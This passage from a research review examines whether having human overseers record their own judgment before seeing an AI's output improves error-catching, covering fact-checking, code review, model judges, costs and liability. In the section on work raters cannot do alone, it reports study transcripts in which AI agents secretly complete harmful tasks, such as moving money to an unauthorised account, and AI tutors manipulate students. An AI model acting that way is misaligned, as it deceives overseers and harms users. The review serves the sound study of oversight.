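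The experiment had no commit-first group, but it shows one benefit of the procedure that doesn't depend on how well people revise. Labels that people make before seeing the model's are independent of it, so a team can use them to evaluate the model even if the team prefers the revised labels for training. To guard against anchoring, the annotation project *WhoSaidIt* (2026) revealed the model's labels only after annotators had made their own. The model caught some things they had overlooked. For example, it labelled the speaker of "This doesn't look vegetarian!" as a vegetarian. Because the project didn't test the effect of this order, it doesn't show how the labels would have differed if annotators had seen the model's first.

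Effort may matter as much as anchoring. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), people checked tables of emissions data that an AI had already labelled, and they tended weakly to under-report its errors, which saved them work. The half of participants who liked AI least were more accurate, mainly because they left fewer errors uncorrected. The AI's accuracy on the first three tables did not affect how people treated the next seven. If accepting a label is quicker than correcting it, committing first removes that shortcut, because everyone has to produce a label before seeing the AI's.

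### Code review

A reviewer who starts from an AI's list of faults may never look at the rest of the code. In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024) planted problems such as duplicated code and logic bugs in small programs and had 29 developers review the programs. They asked each developer to review one program unaided, one with a review by GPT-4, and one with a supposedly AI-generated review that the researchers had made sure identified every planted problem.

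Developers given GPT-4's review kept 89% of the issues it raised and mostly commented on the lines it had pointed to, whereas developers working alone commented on a much wider range of places. Those with the review found a larger number of minor problems, but not of serious ones.

These results give some reason to expect commit-first to help. A developer who makes a first pass without the AI's review might cover code that the AI ignored, and could then add the AI's findings to her own. But Tufano and colleagues did not test this, and a developer who knows that an AI review is coming might read less carefully. Current models are also much better at finding bugs than GPT-4 was, so a human's first pass probably adds less now.

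Hiding the AI's list of faults might not be enough, because a reviewer who reads an AI's summary before the code has already seen which points the AI emphasized. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) reports a survey of 996 developers, in which 79% said they used AI to understand a proposed change or to guide their review, and 25% said they used it to decide which changes deserved attention. The survey also found that 89% of developers check whether AI comments on the code are valid. These checks should catch false reports of faults, but finding the faults the AI missed requires someone to read code that it did not comment on.

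Many developers would probably rather not start a code review without AI help. The Swedish company WirelessCar tried two versions of an AI reviewer, one that gave its review at the start and one that answered questions on demand. According to *Rethinking Code Review Workflows with LLM Assistance* (2025), developers generally preferred the first, though this depended on how well they knew the code and how serious the change was.

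### Fact-checking without the AI's verdict

Two studies of human-AI complementarity are closer to preference rating and oversight, and both report results separately for items the AI got right and items it got wrong. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) studies "amplified oversight", which means using AI to help people supervise AI systems, including systems that may surpass humans. Online raters judged whether sentences from Google Gemini's responses were accurate.

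An AI fact-checker rated all 1,918 sentences and was right on 87.7%. The researchers then focused on the 280 sentences where it was least confident. It was right on only 60.5% of these, fewer than unaided humans were. Ten separate groups of raters judged these 280 sentences. One group had no help, and the others saw different parts of the fact-checker's output, which consisted of search results, quoted evidence, reasoning, a verdict and a confidence score.

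Raters who saw the AI's verdict, evidence and reasoning were right on 86% of the sentences the AI got right, compared with 71.3% for unaided raters. But they did significantly worse than unaided raters on the sentences the AI got wrong, as did raters who saw only the verdict and confidence score. Showing the verdict alone caused no significant loss on those sentences. Showing the search results and quoted evidence without the AI's reasoning or verdict was the only kind of help that improved accuracy when the AI was right without reducing it when the AI was wrong.

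Another group saw two complete outputs, one arguing that the sentence was accurate and the other that it was inaccurate. These raters did no worse than unaided ones when the AI's own verdict was wrong, so the contrast seemed to prevent overreliance, but they also did no better when the verdict was right. Jain and colleagues suspect that raters may have ignored the two outputs, which together were twice as long as any other form of help.

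The study tested an alternative to commit-first, in which raters see the AI's research from the start but never its conclusion. None of the ten groups recorded a judgment before seeing the help, so the study did not test commit-first itself. The alternative suits fact-checking, where finding the evidence is much of the work and a first judgment without it may be a guess. A combined method could show raters the evidence, record their verdict and only then reveal the AI's. Revealing the AI's verdict would help only if raters were good at deciding when to switch to it, and the people listening to heart sounds were not.

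The researchers kept the AI's verdict where the AI was confident and used the majority vote of raters given evidence-only help elsewhere. This combination was right on 91.3% of all the sentences, better than either the AI or people alone, which is rare in this field.

The benefit did not last. By a later round, practice had raised unaided raters' accuracy on the full set from 75.1% to 82.7%. Showing them evidence no longer made a significant difference on the low-confidence sentences, and showing them the full output with its verdict and confidence score made them less accurate. Better raters start with more correct judgments that the AI could lead them to abandon, so committing to a judgment first might help experienced raters more than the beginners whom researchers usually recruit.

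### Two suggested answers on harder questions

In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) tried a similar approach on a harder mix of tasks, including graduate-level science, long reading passages and spotting deceptive AI behaviour. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini was right on 68.9% of the items, and the human raters' majority answer was right on 49.9%. Choosing between the two by confidence reached 69.3% at best. Combining them could add little, because people were right and the AI wrong on only 8.9% of the items.

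On 122 items where the AI had low confidence, some raters saw its two most likely answers, each with a short explanation. Others worked through smaller questions that the AI had split the item into. The table compares both groups with unaided raters and also includes the evidence-only help from the fact-checking study.

| Help given | AI-right items, unaided | AI-right items, with help | AI-wrong items, unaided | AI-wrong items, with help |
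| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Search results and quoted evidence (fact-checking) | 71.3% | 79.3% | 61.5% | 64.0% |
| AI's top two answers (mixed tasks) | 43.5% | 60.9% | 19.3% | 24.6% |
| AI divides the item into smaller questions (mixed tasks) | 43.5% | 35.8% | 19.3% | 20.5% |

Showing two answers raised accuracy by 17.4 points when the AI was right (P = 0.006). The 5.3-point gain when the AI was wrong could easily be due to chance (P = 0.21). Xu and colleagues call this overreliance, because raters adopted the AI's suggestion 61% of the time when it was wrong.

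But on the items the AI got wrong, these raters were no less accurate than unaided raters, who judged only 19.3% correctly. The suggestions caused no net loss of correct judgments because unaided raters made few to begin with. Committing first preserves the judgment an overseer would have reached alone, which on these items was wrong about four times in five.

All the raters in this condition saw the AI's answers before responding, so this study had no first-judgment condition either. The researchers' reading of individual items suggests how one might have affected raters. With long passages, a suggestion sometimes directed raters to a detail they would have missed. On other items, raters seem to have formed a firm opinion while reading and then rejected a correct suggestion. Recording that opinion first could make them cling to it more. Raters also tended to favour the AI's first suggestion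 over its second, even when the second was right.

### Work the rater can't do alone

Some of the items were transcripts of AI agents carrying out office tasks, such as organising email or managing accounts. Some of these agents also secretly completed a harmful task. Raters judged whether the agent's behaviour was suspicious. The raters' majority answer was right on 42% of 64 transcripts, and GPT-5-mini was right on 58%. About two-thirds of the transcripts in the full collection were deceptive, so always answering "suspicious" would have been more accurate than either.

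The raters and the AI disagreed on about 60% of these transcripts. Together, the figures imply that the AI was wrong in about 37% of the disagreements, slightly less than its overall error rate of 42%. A first verdict from these raters would therefore have been useless for flagging the AI's errors. The AI's confidence also did not distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones on the deception tasks.

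People did much better on conversations in which an AI tutor might be trying to manipulate a student. The raters' majority verdict was right on 83% of them and the AI on 82%, and their errors hardly overlapped. Raters detected social manipulation, such as steering a conversation towards a researcher's email address, while the AI detected technical threats, such as suspicious links presented as educational resources. Having raters commit to a verdict first would have been valuable here, because people could catch most of the AI's errors.

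A brief trial without the AI could show which of these situations an overseer is in, but only if it resembles the real work. The researchers encouraged people to spend no more than ten minutes on each item, whereas someone reviewing a long agent task may face more logs and code than she can read.

### Committing to part of the judgment

An overseer who can't judge the whole task may still be able to commit to a judgment about part of it. Before she sees what an agent has done, she can list the accounts it may pay, write tests that its program must pass, or decide what result would count as a success, all without knowing how to do the work herself.

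A transcript in the study by Xu and colleagues shows why it may matter who chooses the questions in a review. In it, an agent secretly moved money to an unauthorised account. GPT-5-mini divided the review into 14 questions about matters such as spreadsheet columns and payment checks, none of which covered whether the agent was behaving suspiciously, and answered them all confidently. Dividing reviews into smaller questions in this way produced the wrong answer on every deception item in the low-confidence test set. If a person had first written "did any money go to an account that the instructions don't mention?", that question would have stayed in the review however the AI divided up the rest.

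Writing tests first works in a similar way. A programmer who writes tests from the specification, before seeing the code, can't be influenced by it. If she writes them afterwards, she may only check that the program does what it already does. A failed test is also harder to dismiss than a reviewer's doubts. But tests cover only the problems somebody anticipated, and an agent can pass all of them while doing damage elsewhere. An overseer who treated her list of tests as complete would miss any problem she hadn't thought of, even if she caught the ones the AI had overlooked.

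Zhu, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *(Human) Attention Is (Still) All You Need*, tested AI systems that carry out social science research, using a workflow in which a person makes some commitments early. In one version, the AI ran the whole project. In the other, a person chose the research question and reviewed the strategy for separating cause from coincidence before any results were visible, then decided at the end whether the work was fit to publish. Critical failures, such as invented references or questions that could not be answered with the data, occurred in 72 of 100 projects run by the AI alone and 16 of 100 with the human decisions.

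Early commitment can't explain the whole difference. The second version also used fixed, reproducible code to prepare the data and calculate the results, while the first let the language model write its own. A further 80 runs suggested that the code and the human decisions each contributed. The person could also withhold a flawed paper at the end, which is a final check rather than an advance commitment. In 35% of projects, expert reviewers did not find the strategy for establishing cause and effect credible, even with these safeguards.

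Zhu and colleagues had decisions come before results, but the person chose from questions the AI had already generated. This also made the early decisions less independent than those of a commit-first overseer.

### Model judges that commit first

Developers also use language models as judges, to grade other models' answers or look for faults in code. Commit-first is easy to enforce with a model because a program can withhold material until the model gives a verdict. Each trial also costs little. In *Trusting the Tool*, Liu and Gao (2026) tested commit-first on models auditing C and C++ functions for security vulnerabilities.

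The models received notes from a program that analyses code. Some notes were true, but the researchers also wrote false assurances, which claimed the code contained a safety check it lacked, and false alarms, which claimed an existing check was missing. Across 11 model configurations, false assurances lowered detection of real vulnerabilities by up to 19 percentage points compared with true notes about the same operations. False alarms never significantly reduced accuracy.

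An alarm usually led the model to the relevant line, where it found the check, while an assurance gave it a reason to look elsewhere. This resembles automation bias in people. When the researchers told one model, deepseek-chat, to examine each claim, it refuted 76% of the false assurances and 79% of the false alarms.

In the commit-first version, deepseek-chat audited the function without notes and gave a verdict, then received the notes and reconsidered. This raised accuracy by 5 points when all the notes were true (P = 0.023), and no other method produced a measurable benefit from true notes. It did little against false assurances. The table compares it with methods in which a separate request to the model checked each note against the code.

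| Method | Change in accuracy under false assurances (percentage points) |
| --- | --- |
| Commit to a verdict, then see the notes | +5 |
| Check notes separately and hide the refuted ones | +6 |
| Check notes separately and show which ones the code contradicts | +13 |
| Commit first, then see the notes with the contradicted ones marked | +6 |

Liu and Gao got these results on the functions they used to choose a method. They then tested only the best method, showing the contradicted notes, on 300 new pairs of functions. It raised deepseek-chat's accuracy under false assurances from 54% to 66% (P = 0.002). A second model, qwen-plus, improved from 78% to 84%, which was not significant. They did not test commit-first on new functions, and its gains might not hold there. An earlier method in the same study had raised accuracy by 18 points on the functions used to select it but by only about 8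 on new ones.

It makes sense that checking claims worked better, because a model that only commits to a verdict first still reads the false assurance without checking it. If the model missed the vulnerability, the assurance seems to confirm its mistake, and if it found the vulnerability, the assurance gives it a reason to back down. The physician who searched her file for the electromyogram also checked a claim. Committing to myasthenia gravis gave her a reason to look, but the search exposed the error. A commit-first procedure for people could add this step by asking them to verify the AI's main claims before they revise their judgments.

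#### Writing the answer before reading the responses

A model judge can also solve a problem before grading other solutions to it. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) tested this with GPT-4. With an ordinary prompt, GPT-4 misjudged 14 of 20 comparisons between answers to maths questions. When the prompt showed it the answers but told it to solve the problem itself first, it misjudged 6. When it solved the problem separately and then received its own solution as a reference, it misjudged 3.

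The sample is tiny and GPT-4 is long out of date, but the comparison is close to a direct test of commit-first. When GPT-4 could see the answers it was grading, it often copied their mistakes into its own working. The method depends on the judge, whether a model or a person, being able to solve the problem. If a judge makes the same mistake as the model it is grading, its reference answer will reward that mistake, and models' errors overlap more with other models' errors than with people's.

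Writing down smaller judgments while looking at the responses may not have the same benefit. *The Effects of Incremental Instruction Delivery on Language-Model Creative Writing* (2026) compared a simple judge with one that recorded how well each story met each requirement before stating a preference. When the researchers swapped the order of the two stories, the simple judge kept its preference on instruction following in 76.7% of cases and the second judge in 70.0%. For overall quality, the figures were 83.3% and 80.0%. With 30 pairs of stories, these gaps amount to two pairs and one pair, so they give no sign of a benefit but don't establish harm. This test also doesn't measure whether the preferences were accurate.

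#### Whether the first verdict survives

A model's first verdict may be easy to overturn. Wu had 15 models choose between pairs of chatbot responses and then pressed them to change their choice. Among the 13 models with clean results, the median model changed its choice 91.4% of the time. The choices were matters of preference, so changing them was not necessarily a mistake, but a judge that nearly always yields adds little independent judgment once someone argues with it.

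The models were better at resisting a calm false statement that they had chosen the other response. Nine of the 15 accepted it no more than 1.5% of the time. For some models, resistance depended on having their earlier reasons in the conversation. DeepSeek-R1 accepted the false statement 1.5% of the time when it had explained its choice and 51.7% when it had given only the choice. A system that uses model judges should therefore record their reasons and save the first verdict where later messages can't change it.

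### When the AI sees the human's answer

An AI can also anchor on human judgments. In Everett's trial, the AI gave the same diagnoses as physicians far more often when it had seen theirs. Some of these shared diagnoses were surely correct, and the AI could add its own, but many of its apparent confirmations were probably repetition rather than independent agreement.

In the earlier yes/no example with independent errors, the AI contradicts the reviewer on 190 of her 200 errors. If the AI instead copied her answer in 45% of cases, whether or not she was right, it would contradict her on only about 105 errors and agree with her on about 95, up from 10. Each of those agreements would make her more confident in a wrong answer.

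Commit-first creates this risk whenever the overseer records her judgment in the same conversation where the AI gives its own, as Everett's physicians did. Software can avoid this by giving the AI only the case, saving its output, and showing it to her after she has answered. The same method works for an AI critique of a chatbot's responses, since the critic needs to see the responses but not her rating. If she also wants the AI to comment on her reasoning, it can do that afterwards, and she can compare its new answer with the saved one to see whether her answer changed it.

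## What committing first costs, and whether people comply

Recording a judgment before seeing the AI's takes time, but the amount differed between trials. The table gives average times from two trials of commit-first and from the trial of the SLOW checklist, which had no AI but shows how much time another forcing step can take.

| Trial | Without the extra step | With it | Extra time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
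| Everett and colleagues, one case, everyone | 631 seconds | 688 seconds | 57 seconds (9%) |
| The same, without people who broke protocol | 631 seconds | 723 seconds | 92 seconds (15%) |
| Fogliato and colleagues, one X-ray | about 190 seconds | about 190 seconds | about 0 |
| O’Sullivan and Schofield, ten cases with SLOW | 1,359 seconds | 1,472 seconds | 113 seconds (8%) |

Only the 92-second difference is statistically significant (P = 0.016), and it comes from the least reliable comparison. Everett and colleagues got it by removing six people who had not followed the instructions, all from the commit-first group. Those six must have averaged less than about 580 seconds a case, faster than the AI-first group's average. If they were quick workers, removing them made commit-first look slower than it is, because equally quick workers stayed in the other group. With everyone included, the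 difference was 57 seconds (P = 0.11). In the hour they had, AI-first physicians completed an average of 4 cases each and commit-first physicians 3.4.

The veterinary result is also imprecise. The radiologists' average times ranged from just over a minute per X-ray to more than six minutes. With so much variation among 19 people, commit-first could take anywhere from about 80 seconds less to about 80 seconds longer.

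The procedures also required different amounts of work. The commit-first physicians in Everett's study had to write out their reasoning and paste it into the AI system. The radiologists only had to click a button, and they often spent little time on what it revealed. So a commit-first procedure can take no extra time because people rush the second half, which its designers don't intend.

How much work committing first adds also depends on what reviewers would otherwise do. A reviewer who already works through every case only needs extra time to write down her answer. The procedure is meant for reviewers who usually glance at the AI's answer and approve it, and it adds the most work for them because they now have to do the whole task.

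### The price of catching one more error

Suppose a company pays raters $40 an hour for 100,000 ratings, and each rating takes three minutes when raters see the AI's input first, for a total of 5,000 hours. If committing first adds 9% to the time, the company pays for another 450 hours, or $18,000. If it adds 15%, the company pays for another 750 hours, or $30,000.

Let t be the extra time per item, c the hourly wage, r the AI's accuracy and g the gain in the raters' accuracy on AI-wrong items. Each additional error caught then costs

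tc ÷ ((1 − r)g)

The number of ratings cancels out, but the AI's accuracy matters a lot. The table uses a g of 4 percentage points, the uncertain estimate from the veterinary radiologists. At that g, overseers of a 95% accurate AI would catch 200 more of its 5,000 errors.

| Extra time per rating | Total extra hours | Cost per extra error, AI 95% accurate | Cost per extra error, AI 99% accurate |
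| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 16 seconds (9%) | 450 | $90 | $450 |
| 27 seconds (15%) | 750 | $150 | $750 |
| 3 minutes (100%) | 5,000 | $1,000 | $5,000 |

The last row might apply to a preference rater who must write her own answer before reading the responses. If g were 19 points, as it was for forcing in the nutrition experiment, every cost per error would fall by about four-fifths.

Committing first may have a bigger drawback than the time it takes raters. If their accuracy on items the AI got right also fell as much as the veterinary radiologists' did, the company would lose 1,900 correct answers.

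### Whether people follow the procedure

Physicians often say they would judge first even if no one required it. In interviews for *It's still 100% on me* (2026), all but one said they would read the patient's information, make an initial decision, check it against guidelines, and look at the AI's recommendation last. They might not do so at the end of a long shift.

In Everett's trial, all six physicians who broke protocol were in the commit-first group, making up 14% of it. If the order had made no difference, there would have been only about a 5% chance of this happening. But commit-first physicians also had more instructions to break. Some pasted in the case without their own answers, and some did not start a new conversation for each case. Neither is the same as skipping the first judgment, and leaving out their answers may even have made the AI's analysis more independent.

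The trial's conditions made compliance more likely. An earlier version of the paper, *From Tool to Teammate* (2025), reports that a facilitator demonstrated the procedure and stayed available to help, and that participants received $100 or $199 for the session. Reviewers working alone would probably take more shortcuts.

The SLOW trial lost about three-quarters of its recruits, most after one or two questions. The checklist probably wasn't the reason, since O'Sullivan and Schofield assigned people to the two groups in equal proportions and ended up with about as many in each. They suspect that people recruited online quit out of impatience. More worrying for anyone designing a forcing step, those who stayed and had the checklist spent only about 11 seconds longer per case than those without it. That is hardly enough time to consider its questions, and the researchers wondered whether people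 had just clicked through it.

#### Token first answers

Reviewers can also click through a commit-first form without forming a judgment. A preference rater with a quota might choose "response A" every time to unlock the AI's critique. She would then read the critique with no opinion of her own, just as if it had been shown first, and the extra step would only add to the company's labor costs.

Token answers also make the record unreliable. A manager who uses disagreements to monitor the AI would count the rater's arbitrary choices as independent judgments. A chance match with the AI's answer would look as if two reviewers had agreed.

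A form with default answers can hide whether people made a judgment at all. In the veterinary experiment, the form initially set every finding to "no" with a likelihood of 0%, and about three-quarters of the likelihood estimates stayed at 0%. Most findings were in fact absent, so Fogliato and colleagues could not tell whether a radiologist had considered a finding or left the default alone. A form without defaults would at least require radiologists to choose an answer for each finding.

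The easiest way to check compliance is to time people's responses. A verdict on a heart sound is suspect if someone submits it before the recording ends, but experts can be fast, and anyone who knows about the check can wait before clicking.

A better check compares first answers with known answers. Suppose a rater working without AI is right on 80% of yes/no items. If she enters only token answers, her accuracy will fall to about 50%, and 50 test items should be enough to detect it. If she enters token answers on only a fifth of items, her accuracy will fall to 74%, and reliably detecting that takes roughly 370 test items. When one answer is much more common than the other, the check also has to score the rare cases separately, because a rater who always chose the common answer would score well overall.

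Seeded errors, which are test items with a deliberately wrong AI answer, help show what is going wrong. A rater whose first answers on these items are usually right but whose final answers are wrong is deferring to the AI. If her first answers are no better than chance and she nearly always switches, she probably either isn't trying to judge the items or can't. A few unassisted items would help distinguish between these explanations. If seeding exposes raters to far more errors than the real AI makes, they may become too suspicious of it.

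### What users and patients think of it

People in the nutrition experiment did not strongly dislike the forcing designs. On a five-point scale, they rated their wish to use the system frequently at 3.62 with the forcing designs and 3.78 with AI-first, and their trust in the AI at 3.72 and 3.91, but neither difference was significant. They found the forcing designs more complex (2.95 against 2.64) but not more difficult. Buçinca and colleagues did not report separate ratings for "update", the commit-first design.

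They also found that people who trusted and liked the AI more did worse on the meals it got wrong. This could be because people who trust an AI tend to follow it. Either way, a company that chose its review procedure by user satisfaction might choose the one that catches fewer errors.

The veterinary radiologists reacted less favorably to committing first. When asked whether the AI made them faster, the AI-first group gave an average rating of 4.2 out of 7 and the commit-first group 2.5 (P = 0.05), although their measured times were similar. The commit-first group also found the AI useful on fewer X-rays, and the gap grew from less than 10 percentage points on the first five X-rays to as much as 30 on the last five. With only 19 radiologists, the growing gap may be noise, but it suggests that a short trial could miss a decline in acceptance. The radiologists may also have been right, since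 an AI's answer is less useful to somebody who has already read the X-ray.

The physicians in Everett's study liked both orders, and at least 95% of each group said they would use the tool in their daily work. They had volunteered for a study of AI, and their system explained its reasoning, so reviewers who have no choice of tool may be less satisfied.

Patients seem to trust a decision more when their doctor judges before seeing an AI's diagnosis. Schaffernak, Cecil and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Type and Timing of Clinician-Facing AI Support on Patient Trust*, asked 570 people in Germany to imagine four eye appointments. People rated their trust in the decision at 5.35 out of 7 when the doctor assessed the scans before seeing the AI's suggested diagnosis, 4.87 when the doctor considered the scans and the suggestion together, and 5.17 when the doctor used no AI. The timing made almost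 no difference when the AI only highlighted features of the scans.

The order had little effect on whether people would follow the doctor's advice. Ratings were 5.67 for commit-first and 5.38 for AI-first, and the difference was not significant. Participants were 25 years old on average, and most were part-time students. In real appointments, patients may not know which order the doctor used unless she tells them.

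### Disagreements in court

Commit-first also creates a record of the overseer's disagreements with the AI, which a lawyer might later use. Bettelheim's *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Axios, November 2026) describes research into this risk. The main figures come from a 2025 *NEJM AI* study led by Michael Bernstein of Brown University. More than 1,300 members of the public acted as jurors in invented malpractice cases, according to Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025).

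One study gave jurors a case in which a radiologist missed bleeding in a patient's brain. Jurors were harsher on the radiologist when an AI had found the bleed, though telling them the AI's error rates made them more lenient. The study did not vary when the radiologist saw the AI's result. *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, by Bernstein and colleagues, varied that timing with another 282 people. The table combines the two studies.

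| What jurors read about the missed bleed | Sided with the patient |
| --- | --- |
| No AI | 56% |
| The AI missed it too | 50% |
| The AI found it | 73% |
| The AI found it, and the radiologist read the scan once, after seeing the AI's result | 75% |
| The AI found it, and the radiologist read the scan alone, then again with the AI's result | 53% |

Reading first therefore seems to protect a radiologist who disagrees with a correct AI, returning her risk of liability to about what it would be without AI. The comparison between the last two rows (P = 0.0002) is the strongest because the researchers assigned jurors to them at random. But the radiologist who read first also read the scan twice, and jurors may have rewarded the extra care more than the order. Bernstein told AJMC (2026), a journal of managed care, that practices would have to weigh the lower liability against the longer reading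 time.

The record that might look worst in court would show a radiologist writing down the right diagnosis and then changing it to match the AI's wrong one. Neither study tested such a record. If the radiologist sees the AI's answer first, this evidence doesn't exist, because nobody knows what she would have concluded alone.

Fear of being sued could also weaken the procedure. Grayson Baird, who worked on both studies, says in Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* that radiologists have strong incentives not to disagree with AI, and that this leads to unnecessary tests and anxiety for patients. A radiologist who has correctly recorded "no bleed" may then defer to the AI's false alarm because overruling it feels too risky.

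### Keeping skills

An overseer who stops working through cases may eventually be unable to check the AI. Residents worry about this, and one interviewed for *It's still 100% on me* said they were still developing their own critical thinking. If committing first preserves skills, it could be worth doing even when it does not improve immediate decisions.

The best-known evidence that AI erodes skills comes from colonoscopy. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) describes a study of 19 experienced endoscopists whose clinics had introduced AI. In procedures they did without AI, the share of patients in whom they found adenomas (growths that can become cancerous) fell from 28.4% before the introduction to 22.4% after it. But the patients in the two periods differed in ways that affect detection. The number of adenomas found per procedure also did not fall significantly, which is hard to explain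 if the doctors had lost skill. The study did not test whether judging first would have prevented a decline.

Fan's experiment is more relevant. The medical students who did best in it had practised with an AI that only asked for their reasoning. Bihorac notes that the analysis included 389 of the 496 randomly assigned students. Losing over a fifth of them could bias the comparison if weaker students were more likely to leave some groups than others. The result is also based on how students did on one case, a week after practice ended.

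The experiment did not test commit-first, and its participants were still learning. An experienced physician might need much less practice to keep a skill than a student needs to acquire it, but neither would get any practice from giving token answers.

### Every item, the risky ones or a random sample

An organisation can reduce these burdens by using commit-first on only some items. Buçinca and colleagues suggest reserving forcing for the small share of cases where it is likely to improve the decision substantially, based on the AI's uncertainty and how much the reviewer enjoys effortful thinking. Fogliato and colleagues suggest using the AI's confidence to decide whether the reviewer commits before or after seeing its output. Neither team tested its proposal.

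The table compares the options for the company with 100,000 ratings and a 95% accurate AI. It assumes that the 20% of items on which the AI is least confident contain 60% of its errors. It also assumes that, where the company uses it, committing first adds 16 seconds to each rating, and that raters gain 4 points on items the AI gets wrong and lose 2 points on items it gets right.

| Where raters commit first | Extra hours | Extra AI errors caught | Correct answers lost |
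| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Every item | 450 | 200 | 1,900 |
| The least confident 20% | 90 | 120 | 340 |
| A random 5% | 22.5 | 10 | 95 |

Choosing items by the AI's confidence keeps most of the benefit and takes a fifth of the time. Leaving time aside, it is worthwhile once a missed error does about three times as much harm as a lost correct answer. For committing first on every item, the threshold is nearly ten times. But choosing by confidence doesn't help with the 2,000 errors the AI makes confidently, which raters are least likely to question. The company could catch some of these by also choosing items where a mistake would do the most harm, such as an AI agent's request to transfer money, however confident the AI is.

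Having raters commit first on a random 5% of items catches very few extra errors, but it is useful for measurement. If raters and the AI normally disagree on 23% of items, a sample of 5,000 measures that rate to within about 1.2 percentage points, so a sudden failure in the AI would be noticeable. The sample also shows how accurate raters are before they see the AI's answer, which the company can't learn from items where they saw it first. Committing first also gives raters some regular practice. A physician who sees 20 patients a day would diagnose about one of them before consulting the AI, though nobody knows whether that is enough to maintain her skill.

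If reviewers had to commit first only on uncertain items, they would also soon learn that a request for their own answer means the AI is unsure and that no request means it is confident, much as the German radiologists could infer something from a missing "normal" tag. Adding a random 5% of the remaining items would make this hint less reliable. For this company, that would bring the total to 108 extra hours, about a quarter of the extra time needed for raters to commit first on everything.
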